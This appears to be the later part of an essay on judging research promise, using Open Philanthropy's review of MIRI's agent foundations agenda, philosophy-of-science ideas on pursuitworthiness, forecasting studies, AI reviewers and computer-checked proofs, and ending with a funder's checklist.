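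Soares blamed himself for some of Dewey's difficulty. He had let their early conversations focus on which specific AI failure each piece of research would prevent, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and they discovered many misunderstandings. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain the ideas back to him much sooner, which would have taken an hour or two out of the hundred.

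Commenters later argued about whether the reviewers had judged the theory or only its technical difficulty. One participant in the review pointed to a report in which the reviewer asked why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to study, and complained that the paper didn't address how long the computations would take. A commenter more sympathetic to MIRI accepted that this was criticism of the theory itself. The remaining disagreement was over what to conclude when a group can't explain the value of its work, and he was more willing than Open Philanthropy to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

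### Dewey's 2017 assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that the review had covered. He thought that, if it reached maturity, it had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He would have said about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work, but he halved that because other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

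Dewey's main doubt was whether MIRI's theory would ever apply to real systems. The closest existing work was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Dewey knew of no case in which such a complete description had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a working AI system, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them. Soares replied that AIXI mainly combined ideas the field already had, and that the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better comparisons. But Soares picked those theories knowing that they had become extremely useful. Dewey's failure to find an example in the work most similar to MIRI's is better evidence, though there is very little such work.

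Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers had become advocates of the work. MIRI's defenders could blame its odd reputation, so he looked at how its other ideas had fared. Academics had taken up corrigibility and the alignment problem despite that reputation. The reviewers had also described the papers' aims accurately and praised the HOL paper, which people who were simply prejudiced against MIRI would have been less likely to do. Any funder can easily compare how a group's ideas have fared if the group works on several topics.

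Dewey made an exception for MIRI's decision theory. He was fairly sure it was good philosophy, though it had persuaded few philosophers, because the very few he knew to have studied it seriously thought well of it. The exception is consistent, since the expert opinions he had were favourable in this case and mostly unfavourable in the other. But a handful of philosophers is a weak basis for confidence, and William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz later published mostly negative opinions of functional decision theory.

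Dewey thought a 10% chance was still enough reason for somebody to do the work, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Later that year, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI.

### What has happened since

The 2017 grant owed much to an outside researcher's praise for logical induction, the one result that no outside reviewer had assessed in 2016. Open Philanthropy's support continued to grow, reaching $4.38 million in 2020, nearly nine times the 2016 grant, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

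In that update, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant a mostly unpublished programme that MIRI had started in 2017, separate from its work on agent foundations. The programme sought a new basis for AI that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. Soares could not say whether the idea, the execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. The failure is therefore evidence about how well MIRI's leaders chose among their own projects, and only very indirect evidence about the papers reviewed in 2016. One of those papers, "Optimal Predictors", did better than its reception suggested. The Journal of Applied Logics published what appears to be a revised version in 2020.

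MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about the whole alignment field and thought any technical work was unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement was as much about the time left as about theory, and MIRI was still supporting some alignment research at the end of that year (MIRI, 2024). In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This was his personal opinion, and he had an obvious interest in judging the team favourably.

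The advisers' warning about deep learning looks more relevant now than it did in 2016. Ten years into their 20-year window, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, and training on human judgements, which Dewey preferred, has become standard. So far the sceptics have been right about which methods would matter in practice. Their larger claim, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the danger, is still untested, because nobody yet knows whether people can control much more capable systems without such a theory.

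### Worth believing and worth working on

Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it, but much of the argument about MIRI confused the two. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* explains the distinction, which comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for example when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. They pursue a theory when they decide to work on it, and they can reasonably pursue one that is less believable than its rivals.

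Fleisher gives a medical example in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022). In 1980, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had only a few promising results when they began to investigate whether bacteria caused many ulcers. An expert at the time should have said they were probably wrong, but could still have recommended funding the research, which eventually won them a Nobel Prize.

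Philosophers have proposed several signs of promise. Laudan looked at how quickly a theory was solving problems. Others look for suggestive analogies, or for questions that lead directly to new experiments. Fleisher discusses testability at length because it clearly separates promise from truth. Most testable theories are false, so being testable is poor evidence that a theory is right, but researchers learn something from a test whichever way it comes out. Duerr and Fischer describe how physicists made a similar argument for looking for the Higgs boson, expecting to learn a great deal whether or not they found it.

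Duerr and Fischer would also weigh the expected gain against the cost. A cheap project can be worth pursuing even if its chance of success is too low to justify an expensive one. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether a project is worth pursuing also depends on who is deciding and what they want to achieve. A doctoral student who needs a job may be wise to avoid agent foundations, even though it may be wise for a field with hundreds of researchers to have ten people working on it. A funder also has to choose a set of projects, and the most promising one may use up a budget that could have paid for two others that are better together.

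Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift is the standard historical example, and the philosopher who criticised the 2017 grant relied on it too. Wegener had evidence from several sciences that the continents had once been joined, but no adequate explanation of what moved them. In the last revision of his book, in 1929, he wrote that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared," as NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* recounts. The missing mechanism was a good reason for geologists not to accept the theory, but a much weaker reason not to work on it, since they knew what to look for.

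Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that, a little more than fifty years before their article, continental drift was still barely a working hypothesis and interested only a few scientists. They add that modern plate tectonics is quite different from Wegener's original theory. A funder who backed him in 1915 would have picked the right question, even though much of his answer was wrong, and most good bets on young theories may turn out this way.

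By Laudan's standard, agent foundations was doing well in 2016. MIRI had found that the simple methods behind "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" clashed, and within months its attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction. The agenda was also cheap, since MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year. But the agenda did badly on testability, because no experiment on an AI system could show that the definitions were wrong. The philosophers' criteria include no rule for weighing quick progress on a theory's own problems against a weak connection to anything outside it, which is roughly what Dewey and Soares disagreed about.

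### How accurate early judgements are

Experts often disagree about which research is promising. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 reviewers scored 25 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. The agency had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment mainly shows that reviewers can't reliably rank good applications. Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments also couldn't pick out the best papers, though they could spot weak ones.

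People do better with narrower questions that have definite answers. Researchers in psychology and economics have bet on whether other teams could reproduce the results of published experiments. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts for 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. The betting markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the findings, and simple surveys did almost as well. A funder could use this method for an experimental safety paper, for instance by asking specialists to forecast whether a model would still misbehave after a milder instruction. The method wouldn't work for a twenty-year agenda, because nobody could settle the bets for a long time.

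Forecasting which untried idea will work is harder. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed experts pairs of AI research ideas and asked which one had performed better in tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model the researchers had trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time, but ordinary models also did no better than chance. All the ideas had been good enough for someone to try and publish, so an expert may still be able to recognise a hopeless one.

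AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every paper, but the evidence about their judgement is preliminary. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes a pilot with 55 papers, mostly in economics and policy, that human experts had already been paid to rate. The language model GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the experts' ratings. At 0.5, one set of ratings accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures are probably out of date. They also measure only how closely the model agrees with the experts, and The Unjournal doesn't claim that its experts are always right.

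For now, an AI review is more useful as a list of possible faults to look into than as an overall score. Experts placed one study of forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, while GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th. The experts' most important objection was that the study had trained its predictions on data from the period it was trying to predict, which the AI does not seem to have noticed. For a review of research on child development, the experts criticised the use of a particular questionnaire in India, while the AI concentrated on general statistical methods. The comparison of their criticisms was also unreliable. The Unjournal used a language model for it, and the model scored two comments about different errors as a 90% match.

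Human evaluation costs The Unjournal about $1,700 a paper for two evaluators, including management. That is small next to a $500,000 grant, but finding the right evaluators takes time. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reports that after more than a year of following AI safety, governance and the effects of AI, the organisation had not settled on a strategy. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published a much-discussed argument about the limits of one way of training AI, based partly on slopes he read off charts with unnumbered axes. Six months later, nobody had independently checked his chain of calculations, and newer research had changed what was known about the subject.

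### Proofs that a computer has checked

Theorists can now avoid part of this wait. In 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem about quantum computers. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

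The conjecture concerns how many bits of its input a computer has to read. If a quantum computer reads from its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture states that any such polynomial either hardly varies from one input to another or depends noticeably on at least one bit. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read an influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. A quantum computer then couldn't answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

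In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and that human experts have worked through and understood the argument. The certificate immediately shows that the proof is correct. A similar check would have exposed the gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence" before any professor had to look for them.

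Someone still has to read the definitions, because a computer can verify a theorem that doesn't mean what its authors think it means. Verification also doesn't show that the result is important. In this case specialists had already agreed that it was, since they had wanted the answer for years and had worked out what would follow from it. The theorems of agent foundations rarely answer questions that outsiders were already asking. A Lean proof of every theorem in "Logical Induction" would not resolve Dewey's doubts about whether the theory applies to real AI systems. As AI systems make correct proofs easier to produce, a long list of correct theorems will become weaker evidence that a research agenda is promising.

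### How much repeated rejection should count

If a group has submitted its work for review, an evaluator can estimate how much an acceptance or rejection should change their view of the agenda. Suppose a paper from a promising agenda has a 25% chance of acceptance in each round, and a paper from a weak agenda has a 10% chance.

| Rejections in a row | Chance if promising | Chance if weak | Shift in odds towards weak |
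|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 56% | 81% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 32% | 66% | 2.1 times |
| 8 | 10% | 43% | 4.3 times |

The 32% is the figure from the earlier resubmission calculation. An evaluator who initially gave the agenda a 50% chance of being promising rather than weak should lower that to about one in three after four rejections. One who started at 20% should drop to about 11%.

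A single acceptance outweighs several rejections here. Acceptance at the first attempt multiplies the odds that the agenda is promising by 2.5, and acceptance after three rejections still leaves those odds at about 1.4 times what they were at the start.

The result depends on how well referees can tell promising agendas from weak ones. If they accept 15% of papers from promising agendas and 10% from weak ones, four rejections raise the odds that an agenda is weak by a factor of only about 1.3. These rates may be more realistic for very unusual work. The calculation also treats each round as independent, but the same paper may be rejected four times for the same reason. Four different papers, each rejected once, would usually be stronger evidence about the agenda.

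If the group has submitted nothing, the calculation says nothing about its agenda.

### An order of checks

An evaluator with a few weeks and a modest budget could work through these checks, beginning with the cheapest.

1. Ask the group what it has submitted, what happened and whether you may read the reviews. Take a specific mistake much more seriously than a low score. If it has submitted nothing, ask why and move on to the next check.
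2. Write a page on what the group is trying to do and how the work would help, and ask its members to correct it. Do this before any long discussions.
3. Ask for the group's best result and find out whether it is correct. For a theorem, request a computer-checked proof and get a specialist to read the definitions. For an experiment, look for the comparison that would rule out the most boring explanation.
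4. Pay two close specialists and one person from a neighbouring field to review the work. Ask them separately whether it is sound, whether it addresses the right problem and whether it would help with the larger goal. Let the group reply, and ask someone else to settle any factual disputes.
5. Look for outsiders who have built on the work, under every name it has had. If there are none, see whether the same group's other ideas have done better.
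6. Ask the group to write down what it expects to achieve in the next year and what result would make it give up.
7. Estimate the chance of success, the value of success and the cost. If the work is cheap and the answer is still unclear, make a small grant, and set a date for comparing the results with the group's predictions.
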